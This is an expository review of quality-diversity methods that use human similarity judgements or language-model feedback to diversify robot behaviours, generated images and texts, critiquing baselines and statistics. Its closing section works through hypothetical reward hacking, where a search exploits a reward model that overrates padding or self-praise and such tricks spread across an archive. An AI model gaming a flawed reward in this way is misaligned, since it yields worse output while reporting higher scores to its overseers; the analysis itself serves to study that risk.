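One way to reduce the work is to learn from what people do anyway. Dennler and colleagues let participants browse up to 100 options at a time and try the interesting ones on the robot, which took about 9 seconds per trial. Their method, CLEA, assumes that two options a person tried are more alike than either is to one they ignored, and that two ignored options are more alike than either is to one they tried. If someone tries 5 out of 100, this gives 23,275 sets of three for a triplet loss, but the sets are far from independent because they all come from the same five choices.

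In a second study with 42 new people, Dennler and colleagues learned each person's taste from their rankings. They compared maps of five sizes for each of the three kinds of signal. In 13 of the 15 comparisons, a map trained with CLEA most closely matched the person's taste. For head movements, though, a network with random weights predicted people's choices as well as the best CLEA versions.

Browsing shows what interests people, which may differ from what they find similar. Someone might try a bark and a chime to compare two very different sounds, and CLEA would then move the two closer together on its map. An archive built on that map might keep only one of them. Nobody has yet tested CLEA's maps in a quality-diversity search.

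A program can also choose its questions more carefully, as in *COLLIE* (2026), where people label the clips of robot behaviour that differ most from those already labelled. The method scores each moment in a clip by the logarithm of one plus its average distance from the nearest labelled moments, then adds up the scores. This spreads the questions over many kinds of behaviour, but it doesn't target cases where the model's predictions are uncertain. People label how desirable a behaviour is, so the method would need adapting for similarity judgements.

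Other methods don't ask people for feedback. *AutoQD* reports that its automatic descriptors usually vary far less between repeated runs of the same robot than AURORA's or hand-written ones, so a few runs are enough to place a robot on the map. But a stable descriptor can still measure something nobody cares about. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026), a language model proposes the descriptor from a description of the task and a list of quantities that the simulator can measure. This replaces the expert who would otherwise write the formula, and it could work well when the relevant difference is easy to describe. It helps less with differences that people can see but not describe, which are the main reason for asking similarity questions.

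## What did human-guided diversity do for image generation?

An image generator turns a long list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. Small changes to the numbers usually change the picture slightly, so a quality-diversity program can treat the vector as its solution. The program alters the vector, generates the picture, scores it and puts it in a cell, much as it would with the joint angles of a robot arm, without retraining the generator. Researchers call this latent space illumination and first used it to make video game levels.

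### Faces scored by CLIP

In *Differentiable Quality Diversity*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2021) searched the latent vectors of StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces. They scored each face with CLIP, which rates how well a picture fits a text. The quality score was the fit with "Elon Musk with short hair." The two diversity axes were the fit with "A person with red hair." and the fit with "A man with blue eyes." The user described the desired variety in two sentences, without writing a formula for hair or eye colour.

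Because StyleGAN and CLIP are both neural networks, a program can calculate how to change the latent vector to raise or lower each of the three ratings. Fontaine and Nikolaidis combined the ratings into one function,

$$g = |c_0|\,f + c_1 m_1 + c_2 m_2$$

Here $f$ is the quality, and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the ratings for red hair and blue eyes. The first term always pushes towards higher quality. A positive $c_1$ pushes towards redder hair and a negative $c_1$ pushes away from it, and $c_2$ does the same for blue eyes. Their algorithm, CMA-MEGA, tries many combinations of the three weights and learns which ones improve the archive most.

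| Method | Uses gradients | QD score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | No | 13.9 | 23% |
| CMA-ME (learns which random changes help) | No | 19.0 | 26% |
| CMA-MEGA, plain steps | Yes | 5.4 | 9% |
| CMA-MEGA, steps that adapt their size | Yes | 21.8 | 31% |

The best version filled about a third more cells than MAP-Elites. The gradients alone didn't help, since the version with plain steps came last.

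These scores are a poor measure of how the faces look. In *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022), Fontaine and Nikolaidis warn that a search can reach high CLIP scores with latent vectors unlike those used to train StyleGAN, which often produce poor images. The axes add to the problem because filling the archive requires faces that match "red hair" badly as well as faces that match it well, and a ruined image matches it badly.

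Later versions of the benchmark define each axis with a pair of opposite sentences. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis search for pictures of Tom Cruise, with one axis running from a small child to an elderly person. A ruined picture should fit both sentences about equally badly, so it would tend to land in the middle of the axis. Lin and colleagues describe a harder version, where the target is a detective from a noir film. In all of these tests, someone still has to know beforehand which differences matter and put them into words.

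### Stable Diffusion with learned axes

QDHF removes that requirement by learning the axes from similarity judgements. Ding and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture that fits the prompt remains. The starting noise is the latent vector, a list of 16,384 numbers. To make a new picture, the program adds small random changes to the noise behind a stored picture and runs Stable Diffusion on the result. The quality score is CLIP's rating of how well the picture fits the prompt. The map has two learned axes and is divided into 20 × 20 cells.

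The human guidance was indirect. DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar people would find two images, made all 10,000 similarity judgements during the search. It had been trained on people's judgements of other images, about 20,000 sets of three synthetic ones. At 27 seconds per judgement, one person would have needed 75 hours to make as many.

The main baseline was best-of-n sampling. Stable Diffusion generated 2,000 pictures from random noise, and the program kept the 400 with the highest CLIP scores. A second baseline, best-of-n+, drew 100 random vectors for each picture and used the one farthest from the previous vector, to spread out the noise. The table gives averages over 100 prompts that each describe a single subject, such as "an image of a cat on the sofa". Distance means the average DreamSim distance between two pictures in a set.

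| Method | Distance | Standard deviation of distance | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| QDHF | 0.517 | 0.153 | 68.47 |
| Best-of-n | 0.405 | 0.98 | 67.64 |
| Best-of-n+ | 0.412 | 0.102 | 67.87 |

QDHF's pictures were about 28 per cent farther apart from one another than the baseline's, and they fitted the prompt slightly better according to CLIP. The better fit is more surprising, because the program had picked the baseline's pictures for their CLIP score alone. QDHF could still score well because it made new pictures from good ones, whereas the baseline generated every picture from scratch.

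The standard deviation of 0.98 is almost certainly a misprint, probably for 0.098. DreamSim measures distance as one minus a cosine similarity, so no distance can exceed 2. With a mean of 0.405, the standard deviation can't be higher than about 0.80.

### What people thought of the pictures

DreamSim both guided QDHF's search and measured the diversity of the results, so the higher distance partly reflects what the search was optimized for. The user study provides an independent check. For each of the 100 prompts, 50 online workers saw a grid of 16 pictures from each method, without knowing which method had produced which grid. They said which set they preferred and which was more diverse.

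Ding and colleagues also tried 100 prompts that describe two objects, such as "a brown car and a red clock". Image generators often mix up the details in such prompts, for example by making the car red. For these prompts, the workers compared grids of nine pictures and chose the grid that matched the prompt more accurately.

| Question | QDHF | Best-of-n | Couldn't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which set do you prefer? | 58.4% | 31.9% | 9.7% |
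| Which set is more diverse? | 66.7% | 24.8% | 8.6% |
| Which set is more accurate? (two objects) | 52.8% | 40.6% | 6.4% |

People therefore noticed the extra variety, and more of them liked it than not. Each question drew 5,000 votes, but these weren't independent, because everyone who rated a prompt saw the same two sets. If all 50 workers had always agreed, the votes would have been only as informative as 100 independent ones. QDHF's lead would then be about 2.9 times its standard error for preference and about 1.3 times for accuracy. The workers didn't always agree, so the evidence is stronger than in this worst case, but the accuracy result is the weaker of the two.

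CLIP scores barely reflected the difference in accuracy. On the two-object prompts, QDHF scored 71.77 and best-of-n 71.58, although the average distance between pictures was 0.543 for QDHF and 0.410 for best-of-n. Ding and colleagues point out that pictures with swapped colours can still have high CLIP scores. Variety helps because it gives the generator more chances to get the objects right. Suppose each picture has a 20 per cent chance of being correct. Nine near-copies are all correct or all wrong, so the chance of getting at least one correct picture stays at 20 per cent. With nine independent pictures, it is $1 - 0.8^9$, or about 87 per cent.

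People didn't always prefer more varied pictures. For "a photo of an astronaut riding a horse on mars", most workers found QDHF's pictures more diverse, but over half preferred the baseline's. Their comments suggest that people sometimes want pictures that focus on the subject. A fixed search can't adjust for this, because its input doesn't include how much variety a prompt calls for.

For the prompt "an image of urban downtown", QDHF produced both day and night scenes but little other visible variety. Ding and colleagues think DreamSim probably doesn't generalise well to different cityscapes. If DreamSim rates two street scenes as nearly identical, they are likely to end up in the same cell, and the program keeps only one of them. A person answering the questions could have corrected this during the search.

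### Was the baseline strong enough?

The baseline did not select for diversity. In Ding and colleagues' printed examples, its grid shows the random pictures with the highest CLIP scores, while QDHF's grid samples the archive evenly. A stronger baseline would sort 2,000 random pictures into the same 400 cells and keep the best one in each. Comparing it with QDHF would show how much of the variety came from the search and how much from picking a varied set.

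Best-of-n+ doesn't fill this gap, because it still keeps the pictures with the highest CLIP scores and its attempt to spread out the noise has little effect. In a space with 16,384 dimensions, random vectors are all almost equally far apart, and the farthest of 100 is only about 1 per cent farther away than average. Because the noise changes so little, the failure of best-of-n+ is weak evidence for Ding and colleagues' conclusion that Stable Diffusion has a strong bias towards certain pictures, though the conclusion may be true.

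The baseline's noise was also unusual, if the paper describes it correctly. Diffusion models normally start from bell-curve noise centred on zero, but the baseline drew each number uniformly between 0 and 1. Because the numbers are all positive, the vectors point in roughly the same direction, and two of them have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, compared with about 0 for ordinary noise. The baseline's pictures may therefore have been more alike than Stable Diffusion's usually are, which would exaggerate QDHF's advantage. QDHF may have started from the same kind of noise, but its random changes could gradually move the vectors apart.

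The reported numbers of pictures are also inconsistent. Ding and colleagues say that QDHF generated 2,000 pictures, the same as the baseline, but also that it ran for 200 rounds of 5, which makes 1,000. They say it produced 400 solutions, which would require all 400 cells to be full. If pictures landed in cells at random, with every cell equally likely, 1,000 pictures would leave about 33 cells empty and 2,000 would leave about 3, so 2,000 fits the reported 400 solutions better. If 1,000 is right, QDHF reached its CLIP score with half as many pictures as the baseline, which would make that result more impressive.

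The image experiment supports using an archive to get varied pictures, but its main gap is that it doesn't isolate what the human similarity judgements added. Ding and colleagues didn't compare QDHF on images with AURORA, which learns its axes without judgements, or with QDHF-Base. An archive with axes from PCA might have pleased the workers just as much.

### Example pictures in place of judgements

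People can also describe the variety they want by supplying examples. In *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces*, Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for pictures of hikers suited to different landscapes. A formula for where a hiker is would be hard to write, but landscape photographs are easy to find, so they used 10,000 of them as the cells of an archive. StyleGAN3 generated the hikers' faces, and each face went into the cell of the landscape that CLIP rated most similar to it. The archive had hikers in thick jackets for the mountains and in lighter clothes for the beach.

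The quality of a face combined three terms:

$$f = \frac{f_{\text{prompt}} + f_{\text{landscape}}}{2} - f_{\text{penalty}}$$

The first is the fit with the prompt "A photo of the face of a hiker." and the second is the fit with the landscape. The penalty applies when a latent vector is too far from the ones StyleGAN3 normally uses, which addresses the problem of ruined faces in the earlier benchmark.

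Most faces resemble the same few landscapes, so a search can easily get stuck there. An earlier algorithm, CMA-MAE, tries to avoid this by giving each cell a discount, which rises as the search finds good solutions in that cell. It favours solutions whose quality exceeds the discount by the widest margin:

$$\Delta = f - \text{discount}$$

But two faces in the same cell always get the same discount. If they are equally good, CMA-MAE ranks them equally, even if one is closer to an unexplored landscape.

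Discount Model Search replaces the table of discounts with a neural network that predicts the discount from the picture itself. Suppose two faces in one cell both have a quality of 0.6. The network might predict a discount of 0.5 for the first and 0.4 for the second, because the second looks less like the pictures the search has already made. Their margins are then 0.1 and 0.2, so the search moves towards the second.

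After each round, the program trains the network on new targets. If a solution's quality $f$ is higher than the predicted discount $t$, the new target is

$$t' = (1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha f$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a discount of 0.5 and a quality of 0.6 give a new target of 0.51, so the search keeps improving solutions in the same region for a while before moving on. In the hiker test $\alpha$ was 1, which raises the target to 0.6, so the search moves on sooner. The program also trains the network to predict the lowest possible discount for a sample of empty cells. When Tjanaka and colleagues left this out in tests on simpler problems, the network gave high discounts to places the search had never visited, and the search then ignored those places.

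The table shows the average results of five runs per method. Every run generated 360,000 faces.

| Method | Landscapes with a hiker | QD score |
|---|---|---|
| Discount Model Search | 3.77% | 215 |
| CMA-MAE | 1.56% | 15 |
| MAP-Elites, blending two parents | 7.49% | −51,827 |

Discount Model Search did significantly better than CMA-MAE on both measures. It filled only 377 of the 10,000 cells, although some landscapes may not be the closest match for any face. Its difference from MAP-Elites was not statistically significant on either measure, because MAP-Elites' results varied greatly between runs. However, dividing the QD score by the number of filled cells gives about 0.57 per face for Discount Model Search and about −69 for MAP-Elites. An ordinary face scores between 0 and 1, so MAP-Elites got its higher coverage from latent vectors far outside the normal range, which makes coverage alone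 a misleading way to rank the methods.

Tjanaka and colleagues also used arrangements of 30 triangles to imitate 1,000 small pictures. With pictures of clothing, Discount Model Search filled 72 per cent of the cells and CMA-MAE filled 64 per cent. With handwritten digits, both methods filled more than 99 per cent, so Discount Model Search mainly helps where some cells are hard to reach.

Supplying photographs takes less work than answering thousands of questions, if a suitable collection already exists. But the photographs show only which landscapes the user wants. CLIP matches faces to those landscapes and then rates how well the two go together, so the score can't reveal a mistaken match, and Tjanaka and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the hikers. If CLIP associates people of a certain appearance with deserts, for example, the archive could repeat that stereotype. The researchers warn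 that their method may amplify biases in the photographs, the generator and CLIP, and suggest managing the data carefully.

### Newer image generators

Lack of variety also affects generators newer than Stable Diffusion 2.1. *Uncovering the Generative Landscape of Diffusion Models* (Janmohamed, Correia and colleagues, 2026) reports that large models often produce pictures with nearly the same overall structure from different noise, and gives examples from the newer FLUX.1. The paper's method also uses CLIP for quality and DreamSim for diversity, but without the flat map. It uses the 768 numbers DreamSim produces for each picture as the descriptor, and chooses which pictures to keep with Dominated Novelty Search, which needs no grid.

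This avoids the loss of information from reducing hundreds of numbers to two. It also fixes what counts as "different" before the search begins. Every user gets the measure of similarity that DreamSim learned from its labellers, whereas QDHF could in principle learn one from a particular user.

Janmohamed and colleagues found that Dominated Novelty Search kept pictures that were wrong but unusual. A search for a roast turkey might store a live one, because it looked unlike all the better pictures. They therefore rejected every picture below a minimum quality. A poor picture can also enter an empty cell in a grid, but it can take up only that cell.

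They also changed how the program alters its solutions. Randomly changing thousands of numbers is an inefficient way to change what a picture shows. Their program calculates which direction of change most affects the generator's internal features, and moves the solution a random distance in that direction. With FLUX.1, which removes noise in 30 to 50 steps, it can make the change partway through, where it affects the content more. It then runs the steps backwards to find the starting noise that would lead to the changed picture, so all stored solutions have the same form. It applies the same idea to the numbers that encode the prompt.

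The experiments used 36 prompts with SDXL-Turbo, a fast image generator, and 12 with FLUX.1. The paper reports that its method consistently had a better Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) than five other algorithms and seven other ways of altering solutions. FID compares the statistics of a set of generated pictures with those of a reference set, so it reflects both quality and variety. FID doesn't measure whether people prefer the pictures, which the older QDHF study did measure.

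Developers can also get varied pictures without an archive. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) adjusts the noise from which SDXL-Turbo generates a set of pictures to make the set more diverse, with a weak extra reward for matching the prompt. On average, both diversity and CLIP score rose during the adjustment. *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* (2025) also adjusts noise and tests its method on sets of three to five pictures per prompt. Such methods may be enough for someone who wants a handful of different pictures, but an archive is more useful for browsing hundreds of pictures sorted by how they differ.

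A program can vary the prompt instead of the noise. *Evolve to Inspire* (2025) does this with novelty search, using CLIP features to measure how different the resulting pictures are. The original plan was to sort the pictures into a MAP-Elites grid with a vision-language model, but in preliminary experiments such models couldn't reliably place pictures in the right cells or recognise when a picture was new.

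## Can a language model stand in for the human judge of texts?

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (QDAIF; Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for texts that *Evolve to Inspire* adapted for its failed picture grid. One language model writes the texts. Another takes the place of a human judge and provides the AI feedback, which is a judgement of how good each text is and what kind of text it is. MAP-Elites manages the archive. The user supplies a few example texts and describes the quality score and the axes in words, so nobody has to write a formula or answer thousands of similarity questions.

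### One story through the loop

In one test, the program looked for short stories about a spy and a politician and sorted them into 20 cells along an axis from horror to romance. It began with three hand-written examples. In one of them, a member of parliament called Susan gives a party, and a guest in star-shaped glasses is secretly a spy. The program then repeated five steps:

1. Pick a few stories at random from the archive and put them in a prompt, each under the same heading.
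2. Let the writing model continue the prompt. Language models tend to continue a pattern, so it writes another story of the same sort.
3. Ask the judging model a yes-or-no question about the new story's quality.
4. Ask the judging model whether the story is romance or horror. The answer gives the descriptor.
5. Store or discard the story by the usual MAP-Elites rule.

The first two steps replace random mutation, because changing random letters would ruin a story. A language model given three stories usually writes a readable fourth that borrows from them.

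A plain "yes" or "no" would allow only two quality scores, so the program uses the probability that the judging model gave to each answer. Language models supply these as logarithms, and a standard way to turn them into a score between 0 and 1 is

$$q = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{yes}}$ and $\ell_{\text{no}}$ are the log-probabilities of the two answers. If the model assigns "yes" a probability of 72 per cent and "no" 8 per cent, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.9. The same calculation with "romance" and "horror" as the two answers gives the story's position on the axis.

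Suppose the prompt contains the story of Susan's party, and the writing model produces a new story in which the spy falls in love with the host. The judging model gives it 0.9 for quality and 0.97 for romance, so it goes to a cell near the romance end. If the elite there has a quality of 0.8, the new story replaces it. Some rounds later, the program may put the love story in a prompt next to a horror story, and the model may write a romance set in a haunted house. The judging model would have given a lower score to a story that left out the spy. For one cell, the best story from a method that Bradley and colleagues compared with QDAIF had no spy in it.

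The cells vary in width because equal steps in the model's probabilities don't correspond to equal changes in the text. The last cell covers scores from 0.995 to 1, while one near the middle covers 0.2 to 0.5. With 20 equal cells, a story with some romance in it, scored 0.96, would share a cell with an outright love story, scored 0.999. Bradley and colleagues read samples of the texts and found that narrow cells near the ends better matched people's sense of the differences.

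### Opinions and stories

Bradley and colleagues ran four tests. One collected opinions about eating vegetables, from negative to positive. The other three collected spy stories, sorted by genre, by whether the ending was happy or tragic, or by both at once in a grid of 10 × 10 cells. They compared QDAIF with four simpler methods:

- Plain few-shot prompting shows the model the same three hand-written examples every time.
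- Shuffled few-shot prompting changes the order of the examples.
- Random search adds every new text to a pool and draws its examples from there.
- Quality-only search does the same but keeps only the 100 texts with the highest scores.

Each method generated 2,000 texts per run, with five runs per test. QDAIF had a significantly higher QD score than each of the other four methods in every test. With both axes at once, it scored about 84 out of a possible 100. Quality-only search often did no better than plain prompting, and its later texts used similar phrases.

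Bradley and colleagues sorted everything the simpler methods wrote into the same cells as QDAIF's texts and counted only the best text in each cell, a control that the image experiment with QDHF lacked. Since every method benefited from the sorting, QDAIF's lead comes from its search. However, the same model that guided QDAIF also computed the scores.

They also tried novelty search with the model's answers as the descriptor, and admitted only texts rated at least 0.8 for quality to the pool of examples. In the test with two axes, this version came close to QDAIF by the end of the run, but did not do consistently well in the other tests.

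### What readers thought

Six people then rated some of the texts without knowing which method had produced them. Each was either an author of the paper or a selected colleague, so they were not a sample of ordinary readers. For each method and test, they read five texts from one run, and two people read each text. They rated each text from 1 to 5 and put it in one of three categories, such as romance, horror or neither.

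The human QD score adds up the average rating in each category the readers found, then divides by 15, the highest possible total. A set of perfect texts that covers every category scores 1, while a set of five perfect love stories scores only 0.33 because it covers one category.

| Test | Human QD score: few-shot | Human QD score: QDAIF | Rating: few-shot | Rating: QDAIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 1.000 | 0.617 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
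| Stories by genre | 0.650 | 0.767 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Stories by ending | 0.650 | 0.933 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| **Average** | **0.767** | **0.772** | **4.133** | **3.900** |

QDAIF has a clear lead in QD score when the language model judges the texts. When human readers judge them, that lead almost disappears on average, and plain few-shot prompting gets higher average ratings. The results differ by type of text. Few-shot prompting won easily on opinions, while QDAIF won on both kinds of story, in ratings as well as in QD score.

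Both results are uncertain because they rest on so few texts. Shuffling the three examples in the few-shot prompt changed that method's human QD score from 1.000 to 0.728 on opinions and from 0.650 to 0.861 on stories by genre, where it then beat QDAIF. The order of three examples should not matter that much, so differences of this size may be mostly chance.

The study also tested diversity only coarsely. The readers used three categories, while the archive had 20 cells, and the five texts came from cells spread evenly along the axis or from the nearest filled ones. A method could leave half the cells empty and still supply a good text for each category. The texts from few-shot prompting were the best in their cells out of 2,000, so the readers saw better examples than a user would get by running the prompt five times.

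Another problem is that the quality score in the opinions test depended only on whether the text was closely related to the topic. The readers also considered flow and repetition, and QDAIF's opinions repeated phrases such as "I would rather eat scrambled eggs". A repetitive text can be entirely on topic, so the search could find high-scoring texts without avoiding repetition.

The model was better at sorting texts into categories than at rating their quality. Two readers put a text in the same category 73 per cent of the time, and the model agreed with a reader equally often, so it sorted about as well as a second reader from the same group. It matched the readers 82 per cent of the time when they agreed with each other, and 95 per cent of the time when they agreed on a category other than "neither". Its quality scores rose with the readers' ratings over most of the range but not among the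 highest scores, which suggests that some texts had features that raised their scores without making them better.

### When a prompt can ask for a cell

Bradley and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write poems and to judge them. The archive had 25 cells, one for each combination of five genres (haiku, sonnet, ballad, limerick and hymn) and five tones (happy, dark, mysterious, romantic and reflective). GPT-4 matched each poem to the closest genre and tone on these lists and rated it from 1 to 10, so the highest possible QD score was 250. To make a new poem, the program prompted GPT-4 to rewrite a stored one in a different genre and tone. Every method produced 200 poems per run.

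| Method | QD score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a poem 200 times | 76 | 67–85 |
| Rewrite the same starting poem 200 times | 99 | 72–117 |
| QDAIF: rewrite poems from the archive | 130 | 118–145 |

If the stored poems averaged 8 points, QDAIF filled about 16 cells and the plain request filled fewer than 10. Some of the improvement over the plain request comes from rewriting, and the rest comes from the archive. QDAIF still left some cells empty, including ones for limericks.

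Bradley and colleagues then named a random genre and tone in each rewriting request. This guided version filled the whole archive. A method without evolution, which asked for a new poem of a random genre and tone each time, also filled the archive and had about the same QD score. With 200 requests and 25 combinations of genre and tone, this simpler method produced about eight poems of each kind and kept the best of each.

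MAP-Elites has to search because nobody can request a robot that fits a chosen cell of its archive. With a language model, a user can come close to such a request by writing a prompt like "Write a dark haiku." If the user can name every cell and the model can write a text to fit each one, a list of prompts replaces the search, and the archive only stores the best answer to each.

This works only if the model follows the request accurately. GPT-4 didn't always classify a poem as the genre it had been asked to write, and it answered some requests for limericks with hymns in five-line verses. With an older version of GPT-4, from April 2023, simple requests left more cells empty and the guided version of QDAIF scored higher. A comparison of two versions of one model is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that evolution helps less as models get better at following instructions.

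Rewriting is still useful when someone wants variations on a particular text. The first poem in the test was a haiku about "fields of green waves" under a grey sky. In a chain of rewrites, a dark hymn turned these into sombre seas under an ashen canopy, and later poems developed the images further. A dark hymn written from scratch would have no connection to the haiku.

### Who names the axes?

QDAIF searches only for the kinds of variety that someone has put into words. When Bradley and colleagues sorted the spy stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many focused on the hero and neglected the relationship between the two characters. A writer would care about that relationship, but neither the axis nor the quality score rewarded it. Similarly, sorting an archive by genre does not ensure that it keeps both first-person and third-person stories.

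Useful variety can also appear outside the axes, where the QD score doesn't count it. In a programming test, GPT-4 wrote code to sort a list, and the archive arranged the programs by readability and by whether they saved time or memory. QDAIF scored 47 out of 90 and plain requests scored 43, with six of the nine cells filled in both cases. But 53 of QDAIF's 100 programs used a method other than bubble sort, the model's usual choice, compared with 5 of the 100 from plain requests. The archive may not have caused this difference, because QDAIF's prompt asked the model to take a different approach from the program it was rewriting and the plain request did not.

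Bradley and colleagues suggest that a language model could propose axes during the search. In their test, the search started with one axis, either genre or ending, and added the other after 1,000 of the 2,000 rounds. Its final QD score on the full grid was close to that of a search that used both axes from the start. An archive can therefore take on a new axis halfway through, but people had chosen both axes, so the test doesn't show whether a model would choose good ones.

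A language model has since proposed descriptors for robot tasks. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, it also proposes the quality score and the test for success, and the search uses several sets of descriptors together. In simulated examples, this method outperformed a standard quality-diversity search with measures written by experts. A simulator can check whether a robot lifted a cup, but there is no such test for a story, so a poor choice of descriptors would be harder to notice. Choosing them is also hard for people. *Evolve to Inspire* reports that defining suitable descriptors for open-ended image tasks placed a considerable extra demand on the user.

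The hand-written examples also help more than the model's scores indicate. When the search began with texts that the model wrote without examples, the model-scored QD score was perhaps slightly lower, but the difference was within the range of chance. The human QD score fell by half, from 0.772 to 0.383, and the average rating fell from 3.9 to 2.2. The stories included faulty titles and often didn't read like stories. A user who relied on the judging model alone would hardly have noticed this decline in quality.

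### Newer models and direct prompting

The models in these experiments are now old, and later studies don't settle whether an archive still has an advantage over direct prompting. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, improve the archive method. Instead of example texts, they evolve a list of about 32,000 numbers that the language model receives before the task. For creative writing, they describe each text by formulas for its sentiment, formality and readability, and by two numbers derived from an embedding. Across programming and writing tests, they report a QD score 41 per cent higher than QDAIF's, but this doesn't show how either method compares with well-designed direct prompts.

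*StorySpark* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does compare a search with direct prompting, using the recent model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The program searches for story premises, the short ideas from which a writer develops a plot. It builds each premise in five parts: background, main character, event, ending and twist. At every stage it alters and mixes candidates for the next part, and the model scores the unfinished premise for fascination, completeness and originality. Instead of using a grid, StorySpark guarantees each unfinished premise some places in the next stage, which protects weaker premises much as a grid's cells do.

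The model scored 1,000 finished premises from each method out of 100. The best form of direct prompting included a few example premises.

| Method | Overall | Originality |
|---|---|---|
| StorySpark | 86.2 | 83.4 |
| Direct prompting with examples | 85.0 | 79.0 |
| Direct prompting without examples | 82.9 | 76.5 |

GPT-5.2, which was not used in the search, gave StorySpark a similar overall lead of 1.24 points and an even larger one for originality. The gain in originality is therefore not just a quirk of the model that guided the search. But when GPT-5.2 compared premises in pairs, StorySpark came second among the seven methods.

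The search also selected from far more candidates than direct prompting did. With the default settings, it makes and scores 1,602 candidate parts for every 288 finished premises, or between five and six for each. Direct prompting could use a similar budget by writing five premises and keeping the one with the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve with the reported spread of 1.9 points, the best of five would average about 87.2, a point above StorySpark. This would be a fairer comparison, though the selected premises might be less original than StorySpark's.

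People rated only 20 premises per method and didn't rate direct prompting. They gave StorySpark 3.30 out of 5 and gave 3.20 to an older method that combines parts from a fixed collection. They found StorySpark's premises more original but slightly less fascinating.

Other researchers try to get variety from the prompt alone. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) tested ways of asking GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for product ideas. Ideas became more varied when the model drafted a list and then revised it to make the ideas differ more, and when prompts assigned the model different personas or set constraints on the product. Asking for one idea at a time in separate sessions sharply reduced variety, probably because the model couldn't see what it had already suggested. Making the personas more eccentric didn't reliably increase variety.

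A prompt can also get the model to list the kinds of variety. In *Concept-Guided Prompting Strategies Increase Diversity in LLM-Generated Recipe Populations*, Farmer (2026) asked gpt-oss-120b for 100 themes in a single request and then for ten recipes on each theme. The 1,000 recipes covered 47 per cent of the range of meanings that the study measured. Asking for one recipe at a time while listing all the earlier titles covered 35 per cent, and repeating the same request with a different random code covered 13 per cent. The last figure probably understates how much variety ordinary repetition can produce, because Farmer set the model to always choose the most likely next word.

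Farmer didn't run QDAIF or measure how good the recipes were, so the study doesn't show which method would give a cook the better book. The alternative took only 104 requests to produce the themes and recipes, including three to replace missing recipes, whereas QDAIF needs at least three requests for every text it tries: one to write it, one to score it and one to place it on an axis.

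## Does an archive protect against a gamed preference?

If a reward model for poems overrates padding, an archive sorted by length can confine the damage to the cells for long poems. Developers who later discover the flaw still have short poems that it didn't affect.

A person browsing the archive may also notice the flaw sooner. Someone who sees only the padded poem may take it for the tool's normal style, but next to twenty tighter poems it looks bloated.

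### Smaller contests select smaller errors

Dividing the solutions into cells also gives each winner fewer rivals. Suppose a program generates 2,000 equally good texts, and the reward model scores each with a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The winner among all 2,000 has an average error of about 3.4. If the program spreads the texts evenly over 400 cells, each winner beats only four others, and its average error is about 1.2. The errors are invented, but the numbers of texts and cells match those Ding and colleagues report for their image test.

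However, smaller contests also select less for quality. If true quality varies as much as the error does, half of a winner's lead is real and half is luck. The winner among 2,000 is then about 2.4 points better than average, with an error of 2.4, while the average cell winner is only 0.8 points better, with an error of 0.8. The archive reduces the error by optimising less, which a developer could also do by generating five texts and keeping the best. Optimising less helps only where more optimisation would make the outputs worse, as on the falling part of the curves Gao and colleagues measured.

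The user can also lose the benefit by sorting the archive by score and taking the top text, because that text is the highest-scoring of all 2,000 and has the full error of 3.4.

### Breeding adds the errors up

The calculation treats every text as a fresh draw, but MAP-Elites makes new solutions from its elites. If a certain phrase made a text score too high, the text's offspring will often contain that phrase too. Suppose each offspring inherits its parent's whole error plus a new random one, and the best of five survives each round. The average error grows by about 1.2 per round and reaches 3.5 after three rounds, slightly more than in the single large contest. If offspring inherit only half the error, the average levels off at about 2.3. A search that bred only from its top scorers would also accumulate errors, probably faster, so an archive may still slow the accumulation.

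More candidates also compete for each cell as a run goes on, because an elite keeps its cell until something scores higher. In the hiker test by Tjanaka and colleagues, the program generated 360,000 faces and filled 377 cells, or about 950 faces per filled cell. If the errors were random, the best of 950 would have an average error of about 3.2, so little of the protection would remain.

A trick can also spread beyond the cell where it arises, because a parent in one cell can have offspring in another. Vassiliades and Mouret measured how similar the elites' parameters were at different points in a search. Elites in different cells became more alike as the search went on for a robot arm and a mathematical test function, but not for a six-legged robot. They expect elites to share traits that are useful everywhere, such as good balance in a walking robot. Their quality scores were exact formulas,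 so the study doesn't cover gaming, but a trick that raised the score in every cell could spread in the same way.

They also designed a mutation to exploit these similarities. It moves a parent towards or away from another randomly chosen elite, which could help a widespread trick reach new cells sooner.

### Every cell uses the same score

The main objection to the hopeful argument is that an archive changes which solutions compete with each other but not how the program scores them. Whether this matters depends on which parts of the archive a trick works in.

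Suppose an archive has four cells for poems of different lengths, and the reward model is accurate except that it overrates padding and lines that praise the poem itself. Either trick raises a poem's score by 3 and lowers its true quality by 4. Self-praise fits into a poem of any length, but padding works only in long poems. Each entry in the table gives the elite's score, then its true quality.

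| Cell | No tricks | Self-praise | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 7 / 7 | 10 / 3 | 7 / 7 |
| Short | 8 / 8 | 11 / 4 | 8 / 8 |
| Medium | 7 / 7 | 10 / 3 | 7 / 7 |
| Long | 6 / 6 | 9 / 2 | 9 / 2 |
| **Total** | **28 / 28** | **40 / 12** | **31 / 24** |

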